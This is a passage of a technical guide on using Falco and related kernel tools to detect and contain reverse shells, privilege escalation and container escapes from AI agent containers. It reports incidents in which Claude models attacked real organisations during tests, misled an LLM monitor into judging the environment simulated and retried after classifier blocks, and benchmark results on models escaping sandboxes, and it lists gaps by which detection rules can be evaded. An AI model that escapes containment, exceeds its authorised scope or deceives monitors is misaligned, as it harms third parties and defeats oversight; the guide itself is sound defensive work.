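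Most kernel rules check one event at a time. Galletta's system, BPFence, can also take earlier events into account. In one example, it kills a process that tries to start a program after reading an SSH key and connecting to port 22, the usual SSH port. But the example tracks each process separately, and Galletta assumes that attackers won't split the steps between processes to avoid a known policy. An agent splits steps between processes in its ordinary work, because the harness runs each command in a new shell. A policy for agents should therefore track events across the whole container.

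Kernel events don't show what the user wanted, so *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) recommends kernel enforcement for actions that are always forbidden, as a backstop to controls that have more context. Such rules suit actions the container never needs. In an example from *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a sandbox should hold no Kubernetes access token, so Tetragon kills any process that tries to open one. Seccomp can do the same for whole system calls.

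A mistake in a rule does more harm when the rule blocks actions. If a new image moves Python to an unlisted path, a blocking rule makes all 100 of the day's tasks fail, while a detection rule only produces many alerts. Operators should therefore run each rule as an alert first. Sysdig's commercial product, which can block actions and kill any process that gets past the block, also starts its policies in alert mode.

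### When to respond automatically

An automatic response is worthwhile if the losses it prevents outweigh the legitimate work it interrupts:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

Here p is the share of alerts that are real, L is the loss that an immediate response prevents, and C is the cost of interrupting a legitimate task. Suppose L is $10,000 and C is $20, mostly for lost work and a reviewer's time. An immediate response then pays for itself if p is at least 20 ÷ 10,020, or about 1 alert in 500.

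This example uses the earlier forecast of six unlisted spawns a day and assumes that each interrupts a different task. The numbers of real incidents are guesses:

| What triggers the response | False alarms per year | Real incidents per year | Share that are real | Cost of false alarms | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unlisted spawn | 2,190 | 2 | 0.09% | $43,800 | $20,000 |
| Git starts a shell | 4 | 1 | 20% | $80 | $10,000 |

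Stopping the task whenever git starts a shell is clearly worthwhile, but stopping it after every unlisted spawn costs more than it saves. If the container is paused instead, and a reviewer can check and resume it within two minutes, each false alarm might cost only $2, or $4,380 a year in total. Pausing after every unlisted spawn would then be worth it during working hours. At night, with nobody on duty, a task could stay paused until morning.

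L depends on the delay. If an intruder needs one second to steal a credential and the response takes three, the response doesn't prevent the theft, so L includes only the later damage.

For the repair agent, a graded policy could look like this:

| Anomalous spawn | Confidence that something is wrong | Possible harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlisted text tool under a familiar parent | Low | Low | Log it for the next review |
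| An unlisted program that can use the network | Low | High | Alert someone, record system calls, and pause the container if someone is on duty |
| A shell started by git | High | High | Quarantine the pod, record system calls and end the session |
| A program that wasn't in the image | High | High | The same, and replace the session's credentials |
| A spawn with signs of access to the host | High | Very high | Quarantine the pod, cordon the node and call someone immediately |

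Reverse shells and container escapes need further steps in a particular order, which the next two sections describe.

Talon's `dry_run` setting lets an operator see how often a rule would have triggered a response. At 100 legitimate tasks a day, a month without false alarms covers 3,000 tasks. A standard estimate then puts the upper limit on the false alarm rate at 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 per 1,000 tasks, with 95 percent confidence, so the rule could still interrupt a legitimate task as often as once every ten days.

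The policy also needs a limit on the total number of responses, because a faulty image update could trigger the same rule in every agent container at once. An attacker could also trigger it deliberately by planting text that makes many agents run a harmless program that is not on the allowlist. Talon can refuse to delete a pod if too few healthy copies would remain, but this check can also prevent the deletion of a compromised pod, and Talon's label action has no such check. A program outside Talon could turn off automatic responses after, say, five in ten minutes and call a person.

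### Capturing evidence

Falco has been able to record system calls when a rule matches since version 0.42. The project still classed the feature as experimental at its release, and it is off by default. With these settings, Falco records only for the rules the operator chooses:

```yaml
capture:
  enabled: true
  mode: rules
  path_prefix: /var/lib/falco/captures/agent
  default_duration: 5000      # milliseconds
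  max_file_size_mb: 100       # available since version 0.44
```

The operator then adds `capture: true` to each chosen rule, and can change the capture length with `capture_duration`. Falco saves capture files under `/tmp` by default, so if Falco runs in a container, the files are lost when that container is removed. They should go to a directory on the host instead, and a separate job should copy them to another machine.

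If Falco records 20,000 events per second at 200 bytes each, a ten-second recording takes about 40 MB, and a recording reaches the 100 MB limit after 25 seconds. The limit applies to each file, so a long series of alerts can still fill the disk.

A recording starts when Falco detects the suspicious event, as Sysdig explains, so it doesn't show what led up to the alert. The low-priority rule that records every spawn can fill in part of that history if Falco sends the rule's output off the node. If Talon deletes the pod three seconds into a planned ten-second recording, the recording contains only those three seconds of the agent's activity.

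Talon can also collect evidence, including the last lines of a pod's log, a file, network traffic or system calls. But its actions run one after another, so a five-second network capture before the quarantine gives an intruder at least five more seconds. It is usually better to quarantine the pod first, then collect evidence, and delete the pod last. A traffic capture after the quarantine may still show which addresses the agent tries to reach.

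Operators should run the whole sequence on a test pod. Talon's documentation says setting `continue` to true stops any later actions, but its examples and defaults imply the opposite. A mistake with this setting could leave the pod running or delete it before Talon has collected anything.

### Protecting the response engine

A program that can delete pods and change nodes is an attractive target. The permissions Talon needs depend on its actions:

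| Action | Main permission | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Label a pod | Change pods | Remove a quarantine |
| Delete a pod | Delete pods | Shut down services |
| Run a command, download a file or capture traffic | Run commands in pods | Read credentials from any pod it covers |
| Cordon a node | Change nodes | Keep new work off every node |
| Delete a resource after a Kubernetes audit alert | Delete namespaces, secrets and access roles, among others | Destroy much of the cluster |

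The examples in Talon's documentation grant these permissions across the whole cluster. An operator who only quarantines and deletes agent pods can limit Talon to the `agents` namespace and leave out the permission to run commands. Cordoning needs access to nodes, which don't belong to any namespace, so a separate program with no other permissions could do it.

By default, Talon listens for alerts on port 2803 on all of its network addresses, and its configuration reference lists no setting for authenticating the sender. Anyone who can reach the port could probably send a false alert that names a healthy pod. A network policy should allow connections only from Falco or Falcosidekick. Talon should also run on a node without agents, because a process that escapes from an agent container might otherwise steal Talon's credentials.

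Talon can insert fields from an alert into the commands it runs, and one of its examples inserts a file name. The suspect process may have chosen that name, so operators who use this feature should make sure the shell can't run part of the name as a command.

The Kubernetes audit log records the requests that Talon's account makes to the API server. The operator can compare these with the alerts that Talon received and investigate any request without a matching alert. The log should be on a system that Talon can't change.

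## Detecting and containing reverse shells

A reverse shell is a command shell whose input and output travel over an outgoing connection to someone else's machine. Whoever controls that machine can type commands into the container and read the results. Intruders prefer outgoing connections because firewalls usually block incoming ones and often let outgoing traffic through. In an agent container, a planted instruction or a malicious package can start a reverse shell through a single tool call.

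### The sequence of system calls

A process refers to its open files and connections by numbers called file descriptors. By convention, descriptor 0 is standard input, 1 is standard output, and 2 is standard error, which carries error messages. A shell takes its commands from descriptor 0 and writes to 1 and 2, regardless of what they refer to. A simple reverse shell therefore produces this sequence:

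| System calls | Effect |
|---|---|
| socket, connect | A process in the container opens a connection to an outside address |
| dup2 or dup3, up to three times | Descriptors 0, 1 and 2 now refer to that connection |
| execve | A shell starts and keeps those descriptors |

Bash can open a network connection by itself, so a shell that the harness started normally can become a reverse shell without spawning another process. The process allowlist then produces no alert because it permits bash under the harness.

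### Falco's redirect rule

Falco's stable rule "Redirect STDOUT/STDIN to Network Connection in Container" matches the middle step. Falco lists five clauses in its condition, and an event must satisfy all of them:

| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `dup` | A call from the dup family, which makes a second descriptor for the same file or connection | Descriptors that already refer to the connection without such a call |
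| `container` | A process in a container | The same activity on the host |
| `evt.rawres in (0, 1, 2)` | A result of 0, 1 or 2, which is the number of the new descriptor | Ordinary copies to higher numbers |
| `fd.type in ("ipv4", "ipv6")` | A descriptor that refers to an internet connection | Pipes, files, terminals and local sockets |
| `not user_known_stand_streams_redirect_activities` | No match with the operator's own exceptions | Whatever the operator has exempted |

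The condition doesn't mention shells, so renaming the shell makes no difference. But the alert may name the program that prepared the connection, such as Python, because the shell has not started yet. An investigator should look for a spawn by the same process ID immediately afterwards. One reverse shell can cause up to three alerts, one for each descriptor. The rule doesn't check the connection's direction, so it also matches a shell attached to an incoming connection.

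The rule's priority is NOTICE, so an operator who forwards only alerts at WARNING or above won't receive its alerts. That operator should raise the rule's priority for agent containers.

Falco gets the descriptor's type from earlier events, so the rule can fail if the ring buffer dropped the event that created the connection. Operators can test the rule without a real reverse shell. The event-generator released with Falco 0.44 lets a test pass a file descriptor from one step to a later one, so a harmless test program could open a connection to a test server and copy the connection's descriptor to descriptor 0, standard input.

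### Telling a reverse shell from the agent's own shells

A harness would normally collect each command's output through a pipe (a one-way channel between processes), a temporary file or a pseudo-terminal (a software imitation of a terminal). None of these is an internet connection, so the redirect rule shouldn't match. This is an inference from how such programs generally work, and some harnesses may differ. To check, an operator can start a long-running command on a test node and list `/proc/<PID>/fd` for its shell to see what each descriptor refers to.

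The table applies the same reasoning to other cases:

| Case | The shell's input and output | Process with the connection | Does the redirect rule match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness runs a command | Pipe, file or pseudo-terminal | The harness | No |
| An administrator uses `kubectl exec` | Pipe or pseudo-terminal | Software outside the container | No |
| Someone logs in to an SSH server in the container | Usually a pseudo-terminal | The SSH server | Usually not |
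| A debugging tool passes its connection to a shell | Internet connection | The tool and the shell | Yes, a false alarm |
| A simple reverse shell | Internet connection | The shell | Yes |
| A reverse shell that uses a relay program | Pipe or pseudo-terminal | The relay | No, a miss |

The redirect rule can't distinguish a relayed reverse shell from the harness's normal shells. The relay's network connection is one clue, and the process lineage may also help, because an unfamiliar relay will appear as the shell's parent. If the relay is a Python script run by the projects' interpreter, the repair agent's allowlist flags the shell, because it permits Python to start dash for only one exact command.

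For false alarms, Falco suggests tuning the rule by process lineage or image, or limiting it to processes with a terminal. The terminal condition is a poor choice for agents. A harness that runs as a background service usually has no terminal, so a simple reverse shell below it would have none either, and the narrowed rule would miss it. Exempting the agent's whole image would have the same effect. If a debugging tool really does need to attach a shell to a connection, the exception should name the image, the program and the destination:

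```yaml
- macro: user_known_stand_streams_redirect_activities
  condition: >
    (container.image.repository = "registry.example.com/debug-agent"
     and proc.exepath = /usr/local/bin/debug-relay
     and fd.sip = "10.20.0.9")
  override:
    condition: replace
```

This still leaves a gap, because anyone who can control the relay at 10.20.0.9 can use the exempted route.

An administrator's `kubectl exec` with a terminal triggers a different stable rule, "Terminal shell in container". The Falco project recommends comparing these alerts with the Kubernetes audit log, by namespace and pod name, to find the account responsible. If the log has no matching entry, someone may have entered the container directly through the container runtime.

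### Complementary signals

Several of Falco's other rules cover parts of the sequence that the redirect rule misses:

| Signal | Maturity | What it adds | Problem in an agent container |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shell or basic system program uses the network | Incubating | Detects a shell that opens its own connection | Some scripts do this legitimately |
| A network tool such as netcat, socat or nmap starts | Incubating | Detects common relay programs | Noisy if the agent's work needs these tools |
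| Netcat starts with options that let it run another program | Stable | Shows the likely purpose of the tool | Misses a renamed copy |
| An SSH client connects to a non-standard port | Stable | Detects some shells relayed through SSH | Covers only a few ports by default |
| Someone types a reconnaissance command into a terminal | Sandbox | Detects some relays that create a terminal | Matches administrators, and harnesses that use terminals |

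The rule for shells that use the network is the best addition for the repair agent, because the agent's shells start other programs and rarely need to open connections themselves. The agent's image contains no network tools, so the allowlist or the new-binary rule would usually already report any that ran.

These rules match different event types from the redirect rule, so they can all trigger alerts under Falco's "first match wins" setting. Two or three of these alerts from one container within a few seconds are much stronger evidence of a reverse shell than a single alert.

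Version 0.44 also added a sandbox rule called "Reverse Shell from Web Server", which looks for known text patterns in the commands of processes that a web server started. An agent's harness is not on the rule's list of web servers, so enabling it does little for an agent container.

### A list of permitted destinations

Every reverse shell has to make an outbound connection, so checking connections against a list of permitted destinations can detect one regardless of which program opened the connection or how the shell receives its commands. This check also covers the relay that the redirect rule misses.

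An agent container can have a very short list if its traffic passes through a gateway, a separate server that forwards requests to approved services. In this example, the repair agent may contact only a gateway at 10.20.0.5, the repository server at 10.20.0.8 and programs in its own container:

```yaml
- rule: Unlisted destination from repair agent
  desc: The repair agent's container connected to an unapproved address.
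  condition: >
    evt.type = connect and (evt.rawres >= 0 or evt.res = EINPROGRESS)
    and repair_agent
    and fd.sockfamily = ip and fd.l4proto = tcp
    and not fd.snet in ("127.0.0.0/8", "10.20.0.5/32", "10.20.0.8/32")
  output: >
    Unlisted destination | connection=%fd.name path=%proc.exepath
    parent_path=%proc.pexepath command=%proc.cmdline
    container=%container.id pod=%k8s.pod.name ns=%k8s.ns.name
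  priority: WARNING
  source: syscall
  tags: [container, network, agent]
```

Listing outside services by IP address is less reliable because these addresses change and several sites may share one. The gateway can instead check the requested hostname. It can also add the model provider's API key to each request, so the key never enters the container.

A firewall should enforce the same list, because Falco only reports a connection after it has begun. The rule covers TCP, which most reverse shells and web traffic use, and the firewall should also restrict UDP. A connection that the firewall refuses may be the first sign of an intrusion, but Falco may miss it because the call can return an error that the rule doesn't match. The operator should therefore send the firewall's log to the same place as Falco's alerts.

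An intruder can still send commands through permitted destinations. The list should exclude public sites where anyone can post text, because a program in the container can read its instructions there and post the results. The repository server needs similar care, because an agent with permission to push could use a branch in the same way.

### The 2026 Anthropic incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered three incidents, and a longer assessment published on 9 September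 added the fourth.

No outsider had taken control of the agents, so these were not reverse shells into their containers. They are relevant because they show how much depends on where a monitor is placed. The last column is inference and not Anthropic's finding:

| Model | Route to the internet | What it did | What a destination rule on the agent's container would probably have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
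| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Directly from its container | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and obtained production data | The company's address |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials it found during the task | Published a malicious Python package that 15 outside systems installed | Possibly only another machine in the exercise |
| An internal research model | Through the machines it was supposed to attack | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system | Only permitted targets |
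| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The same route as the research model | Broke into a third party's machine and collected more credentials | Only permitted targets |

In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company around action 1,816 and began downloading users' email addresses at action 1,841. An alert on its first connection to the company could have triggered an automatic response that stopped it before the download. The Mythos 5 run would have left far more time, because the model reached the internet at about action 30 and published its package more than 1,300 actions later. However, the alert might have had to come from a monitor at the exit of the exercise's network rather than one on the agent's container.

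A process allowlist would probably have helped much less. The models' task was to break into machines, so scanning tools, scripts and shells were expected. Kernel events also couldn't have shown whether a model believed its target was real or whether anyone had authorised the attack, so investigators needed the transcripts.

Transcripts can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A destination rule doesn't use the agent's reasoning, so it would not have this weakness.

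Anthropic found the incidents by searching old transcripts. The fourth happened in January, and nobody identified it until August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the activity either. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand and reviewing the network logs more thoroughly could have helped.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and allow only the connection to the model's own API. The API keys stay outside the test environment, and testers should verify the configuration before each evaluation. A simple way to check an agent container is to try to reach an outside test server from it and confirm the attempt fails. The operator should repeat the test from every machine the agent can reach, since at least two of the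 four models got out through other machines.

A fixed list is less useful when an agent needs the open internet. In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. An operator in that position needs a gateway or a check on the agent's tool calls to restrict what it may do at each destination.

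### Containing a reverse shell

A redirect alert from an agent container is strong enough evidence to cut the network before anyone has investigated, provided that a trial period has shown few false alarms. This Falco Talon rule uses the quarantine action from the previous section:

```yaml
- rule: Reverse shell in agent container
  match:
    rules:
      - Redirect STDOUT/STDIN to Network Connection in Container
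    output_fields:
      - k8s.ns.name=agents
  actions:
    - action: Quarantine pod
```

The default rule's listed output doesn't include the pod's name or namespace, so the operator should add both.

The order of the remaining steps matters because some of them destroy information that others need:

1. **Cut the network.** This stops the intruder from sending commands and receiving data. The operator should confirm that the existing connection has closed, because some network plugins block only new ones.

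2. **Pause the container.** A program may start deleting files when it loses its connection, so the pause should follow within seconds. Pausing alone is not enough, because other containers in the pod can still use the network and the shell could continue if someone resumed the container.

3. **Save the evidence.** The memory, process list and open connections come first, because they disappear when the container stops. The files in the writable layer and any mounted volumes come next. Investigators should copy everything from the host, because an intruder may have replaced the container's own tools. They also need the harness's log and Falco's alerts.

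4. **Stop the agent's session.** If the harness runs outside the container, it may otherwise send the same task to a new one. In that case, the operator should suspend the session as soon as the network is cut, but must check that this doesn't delete the container before step 3 is complete.

5. **Revoke every credential the container could read.** This includes keys in files and environment variables, the Kubernetes token, and any temporary keys available from the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives credentials to programs on its machines. The list should not depend on evidence that the intruder read a particular key, because a script can read a file without starting a program. A second person should begin this step immediately, since stolen credentials work from anywhere.

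6. **Look for scheduled jobs and changed files.** A job or a git hook on a shared volume could open the connection again after the container is gone. Investigators should also check what the agent sent elsewhere, such as commits, packages and messages.

7. **Rebuild from a clean image.** Deleting the suspicious files from the old container is unreliable, because nobody can be sure of finding them all. The new container needs new credentials and a copy of the project from before the incident.

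8. **Find the instruction or dependency that caused it.** The rebuilt agent should not receive the same task until someone has done this, because the same text or package could open another reverse shell.

Ending the agent's session is more reliable than telling it to stop. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with an added reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90 percent of the replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. In other replays, a safety classifier blocked the model's actions, and it often tried similar ones. The model in these experiments was pursuing its assigned task, but an agent under an intruder's control could also try again if its harness kept running.

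The Mythos 5 incident also shows why the search has to extend beyond the container. One of the 15 systems that installed the package leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database. Pausing the agent's container at that point would have stopped the model, but the package would have stayed online until someone removed it.

Falco's incubating rules can help with step 6 if the operator enabled them before the incident. One reports changes to scheduled jobs, and another reports changes to the configuration files that shells read when they start. To reduce noise, the second rule ignores changes made by shells, so an intruder using a reverse shell could edit those files without causing an alert. Investigators should therefore compare the files with those in the original image even if Falco reported nothing.

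## Detecting and containing privilege escalation and container escapes

Rebuilding a container removes an intruder only if the intruder never got out of it. In privilege escalation, a process gains powers it did not have, for example by becoming root. In a container escape, a process in a container gains access to the host. Escalation often leads to escape, but a process can become root and stay confined, and a badly configured container may let an ordinary command read the host's files without any escalation.

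### Three classes of escape

Escapes fall into three classes, according to the weakness that allowed them:

| Class | What Falco can report beforehand | During the escape | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | A container starts with access it shouldn't have | Use of host disks, devices or namespaces | A container or host process that nobody scheduled |
| Flaw in the container runtime | Usually nothing | A few known patterns | Unfamiliar programs on the host |
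| Flaw in the kernel | Sometimes a new program or an unusual system call | Usually nothing distinctive | An unexplained root process, a crash, or nothing |

The first class gives the earliest warning. A privileged container has all of root's capabilities and can use the host's devices. A host mount makes a host directory available inside the container. The container engine's socket, such as Docker's, lets a process start a new container with full control of the host. All three exist from the moment the container starts, so an alert can arrive before the agent receives its first task.

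Falco has rules called "Launch Privileged Container", "Launch Excessively Capable Container" and "Launch Sensitive Mount Container" for these cases. None of them loads by default, and all have INFO priority because network plugins, storage drivers and security tools often need such access. An agent image has no such excuse, so its own rule can be CRITICAL:

```yaml
- rule: Repair agent started with host privileges
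  desc: The repair agent's container has powers it never needs.
  condition: >
    evt.type in (execve, execveat) and evt.res = SUCCESS
    and repair_agent and proc.vpid = 1
    and (container.privileged = true
         or thread.cap_permitted contains CAP_SYS_ADMIN
         or thread.cap_permitted contains CAP_SYS_MODULE
         or thread.cap_permitted contains CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH)
  output: >
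    Repair agent has host privileges | caps=%thread.cap_permitted
    container=%container.id pod=%k8s.pod.name ns=%k8s.ns.name
  priority: CRITICAL
  source: syscall
  tags: [container, process, agent]
```

The rule misses containers that share the host's process IDs, because their first process doesn't have ID 1. It also doesn't check mounts.

Several rules cover the use of this access. The stable rule for `release_agent`, a file that a sufficiently privileged process can use to make the host run a program, fires when a process opens the file for writing. That may be a second or two before anything runs on the host. Version 0.44 added a sandbox rule for raw disks and memory, and another for host files. The host-file rule matches only paths under `/host`, `/rootfs` and `/hostfs`, so it misses a host directory mounted anywhere else. Both sandbox rules fire on the access itself, so a secret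 may already have leaked by the time of the alert.

An escape through the engine's socket breaks the process lineage, because the engine starts the new container and its processes descend from the runtime, not the agent. Falco's sandbox rule for tools such as docker and kubectl can detect the request, but a Python script can use the socket without starting any of them. The new container is easier to detect than the request. Very few images should run on a node reserved for agents, so the sandbox rule "Launch Disallowed Container" is practical there. An intruder could still choose a permitted image, so the operator also needs the rules for privileged starts.

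A rule for a specific runtime flaw usually exists only after someone has published the flaw, and by then there is usually a patch. Falco's "Modify Container Entrypoint" rule, which is disabled by default, covers a 2019 flaw in runc, the program that Docker and containerd use to create containers. Rashidi describes a later runc flaw, CVE-2024-21626, in which a leaked file descriptor gave a container access to the host's files. Falco's default list has no rule for it.

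The operator can still watch for the consequences. A node reserved for agents runs a short, stable set of programs outside its containers, so a process allowlist suits the host better than most agents. The container's own allowlist also remains useful, because Falco takes a process's container ID from its cgroup. A process that has entered the host's namespaces but kept its cgroup therefore still appears under the agent's container.

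Kernel exploits are the hardest to detect, because they may consist of system calls that ordinary programs also make. Falco may still report the preparations. Its rule "Drop and execute new binary in container" fires if the attacker adds a new program to the container and runs it. Other rules cover rarely used kernel features, such as packet sockets, which bypass the normal network layers, and `userfaultfd`, which lets a program handle its own memory faults. These alerts may arrive minutes or only milliseconds before the escape.

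### How often AI agents escape

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) of how well AI models can escape from containers. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues gave each model a shell in a container and told it to read a file on the host. They planted a known weakness in each of 18 tasks. The host was itself a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still in a sandbox.

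Each model had five runs per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. Experts rated the tasks from level 1, which would take a specialist less than ten minutes, to level 5, which could take one or two hours. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their runs. According to the paper's text, neither succeeded at levels 4 or 5, but the full results list two successful runs by Opus 4.5 on one level-5 task, perhaps because it found an easier flaw than the intended one.

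Within two months, the researchers tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per run. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once and escaped in 84 percent of its runs. The token budget was 40 times larger, so the model may not explain all of the improvement.

The updated paper compares Mythos Preview's 100 percent with 56 percent for Opus 4.5, which seems to conflict with the earlier figure of about half. The paper describes the 56 percent as a share of samples, meaning runs, but it matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18). Mythos Preview's 100 percent is also a share of tasks solved at least once.

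Eight of the tasks involved only mistakes in configuration or permissions, and the other ten involved catalogued software flaws. Dividing the full results this way shows where the newer model improved:

| Model | Escapes through misconfiguration | Escapes through known flaws | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 49 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 38 | 6 of 46 | 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 39 of 40 | 37 of 50 | 84% |

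The older models already escaped from badly configured containers almost every time. When they had to exploit an unpatched runtime or kernel to escape, they failed in most runs, while Mythos Preview failed in only about a quarter.

Most successful escapes in the first round took fewer than 25 messages, so a reviewer who answers an alert after ten minutes may be too late. Many runs cost around a dollar.

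These success rates don't measure detection, because the test had no monitoring and the models had no reason to hide. The rates also don't show how often an agent would try to escape during ordinary work, since the prompt told the models to escape. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which covers the first round, reports that every successful escape used a flaw that was already public.

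Some models escaped by routes the researchers hadn't intended. During development, two of these routes used default login credentials to reach the virtual machine over the network. This kind of escape needs no special system call, but the container must contact the host's address. The destination rule for reverse shells would report that connection unless the host's address is on the allowlist.

### Crashes as a warning sign

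Marchand and colleagues found that the sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, 65 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's, 63 percent of GPT-5.4 Pro's and 47 percent of GPT-5.5's. The models had broken their own sandboxes while trying to escape, typically early in the run. Of the 75 crashes across the newer models, 18 stopped the whole virtual machine and 57 affected only the container or the software that manages it.

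A crash on an agent node should therefore trigger an alert. If the whole node stops, Falco's heartbeat stops too. If only a container or the runtime fails, Kubernetes records the failure but Falco may keep running, so the operator has to collect both signals. Most production crashes will have ordinary causes, such as running out of memory. A crash within a few minutes of an alert about namespaces, kernel modules or new programs is much more suspicious, and the node should not return to service until someone has examined it. Crash alerts mainly detect failed escape attempts, because a successful escape may not cause a crash.

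### Changes of user

Falco's "Non sudo setuid" rule reports attempts to change a process's user ID through the setuid call. It is noisy because many services legitimately switch users. Sysdig's *Falco Changelog 2024* (2024) lists work to reduce its false positives, and Sysdig's *falco rules changelog* records that the company removed the rule from one of its default policies. The rule also excludes processes that are already root and doesn't cover setresuid.

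Two other rules detect attacks on flaws from 2021 in sudo and Polkit's pkexec. These are the two rules that version 0.44 corrected to use the login user ID. Their test is meant to exclude users who are already root:

| Process | `user.uid` | `user.loginuid` | Old test: `user.uid != 0` | New test: `user.loginuid != 0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user's shell | 1000 | 1000 | True | True |
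| sudo, started by that shell | 0 | 1000 | False | True |
| sudo in an agent container | 0 | Not set | False | True |

The old test excluded the event that the rules needed to match. In the last row, the new test is true even if root started sudo, so the correction can't exclude root in an agent container. Both rules remain narrow because they look for particular arguments, and Falco warns that an attacker might avoid the match in the sudo rule.

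Elastic's *Suspicious SUID Binary Execution (Auditd Sequence)* rule instead looks for a non-root user who starts a program such as an interpreter and soon afterwards runs a helper such as sudo, whose effective user ID is root while its real user ID is not. The real ID identifies the user who started the program, and the effective ID determines most of its permissions. Agents start interpreters constantly, so in an agent container the first step is weak evidence of an attack.

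A simpler rule is possible if the image contains no sudo and the whole container runs as an ordinary user. No process in it should then ever be root:

```yaml
- rule: Root process in repair agent
  desc: A program ran as the host's root user.
  condition: >
    evt.type in (execve, execveat) and evt.res = SUCCESS
    and repair_agent and user.uid = 0
  output: >
    Root process in repair agent | path=%proc.exepath
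    parent_path=%proc.pexepath command=%proc.cmdline
    container=%container.id pod=%k8s.pod.name ns=%k8s.ns.name
  priority: CRITICAL
  source: syscall
  tags: [container, users, agent]
```

This rule should come before the allowlist rule, which could otherwise match the same event first. It covers set-user-ID programs as well as kernel flaws that make a process root. It also works in a container with its own user namespace, because Falco reports the host's user IDs. The rule fires only when the root process starts a program, so it misses a Python script that becomes root and continues in the same process.

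### Changes of namespace and code loaded into the kernel

The setns system call moves a process into an existing namespace, and unshare moves it into a new one. Container runtimes use both when they create or enter containers. An intruder may use setns to enter the host's namespaces, or unshare to create a user namespace and gain privileges there that enable another attack.

| Activity | Falco's rule | Known noise | What the rule leaves out |
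|---|---|---|---|
| setns | "Change thread namespace" (incubating) | Container runtimes, network plugins, monitoring tools | A long list of trusted program and parent names |
| unshare | "Change namespace privileges via unshare" (incubating) | Browsers and sandboxing tools | Processes that hold CAP_SYS_ADMIN |
| Loading a kernel module | "Linux Kernel Module Injection Detected" (stable) | Containers that install drivers | Attempts without CAP_SYS_MODULE |
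| Loading an eBPF program | "BPF Program Not Profiled" (incubating) | Monitoring and network tools | Programs on the operator's list |

The exceptions to the setns rule are a particular problem when monitoring the repair agent. One excludes any process whose parent is called tini, the first process in this container, so the rule does not cover the harness or any orphaned process that tini inherits. Another excludes any process whose name starts with "runc", so a process can avoid the rule by renaming itself.

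The kernel-module rule has a different gap. It matches only processes that have CAP_SYS_MODULE, so if the operator has correctly removed that capability, a failed attempt to load a module causes no alert. In an agent container, the failed attempt is the most useful warning because it comes while the isolation is still intact. When a module does load, its code is already running in the kernel by the time Falco reports it.

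The repair agent needs none of these calls, so one rule can report every attempt:

```yaml
- rule: Kernel or namespace call in repair agent
  desc: A process tried to change namespaces or load kernel code.
  condition: >
    evt.type in (setns, unshare, init_module, finit_module, bpf)
    and repair_agent
  output: >
    Kernel or namespace call | call=%evt.type result=%evt.res
    path=%proc.exepath parent_path=%proc.pexepath
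    container=%container.id pod=%k8s.pod.name ns=%k8s.ns.name
  priority: CRITICAL
  source: syscall
  tags: [container, process, agent]
```

The runtime may make some of these calls while it sets up the container. The operator should record a few normal starts and exempt the runtime's calls by the parent's executable path, not its name.

A seccomp filter should also block these calls, as Falco recommends for unshare. The operator should test whether Falco still reports calls that the filter blocks. If it doesn't, the kernel's audit log can record them.

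The system call's result in the alert helps determine the response. If the kernel refused the call, the isolation held at that point, and quarantining the pod is a reasonable first step. A successful kernel module load from an agent container means the whole node is suspect.

### When the sensor can't be trusted

An intruder who controls the kernel can falsify Falco's reports, as described in the threat model, and the heartbeat may continue normally. Microsoft's *container security* notes that a compromised kernel also compromises every container that shares it. A second monitoring tool on the same machine doesn't solve the problem, because it relies on the same kernel.

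The useful evidence is therefore whatever left the machine beforehand, and several details determine whether alerts get away in time:

- **Delay.** In the earlier buffer example, an alert could wait six seconds in the node's memory. If an escape takes two seconds, the intruder may control the kernel before the alert about it has left.
- **Location.** If Falcosidekick runs on the agent's node, an alert that reaches it is still on the compromised machine. Falcosidekick should run on another node.
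- **Storage.** Falco's credential for the alert store should allow it to add records but not change or delete them. Otherwise an intruder who steals the credential can rewrite the history.
- **Capture files.** An intruder may alter any that a separate job hasn't yet copied off the node.

Investigators should choose a cut-off time shortly before the first sign of the escape and treat later reports from that node as unverified until they can corroborate them with another source, such as the cloud provider's network logs, an external firewall or the Kubernetes audit log. A lack of alerts after the cut-off does not show that the intruder has gone.

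### Containing an escape

Deleting the pod stops the processes in its containers. It does not stop a program that the intruder started on the host, remove a kernel module or cancel a stolen credential. It also destroys evidence and frees the node to accept another agent. After a probable escape, the operator has to contain the whole node:

1. **Treat the node as compromised.** Waiting for proof gives the intruder time to spread. The operator should cordon the node but not drain it yet, because draining deletes pods and starts replacements elsewhere. The agent's task also needs to stop, or a replacement may repeat the escape on a healthy node.

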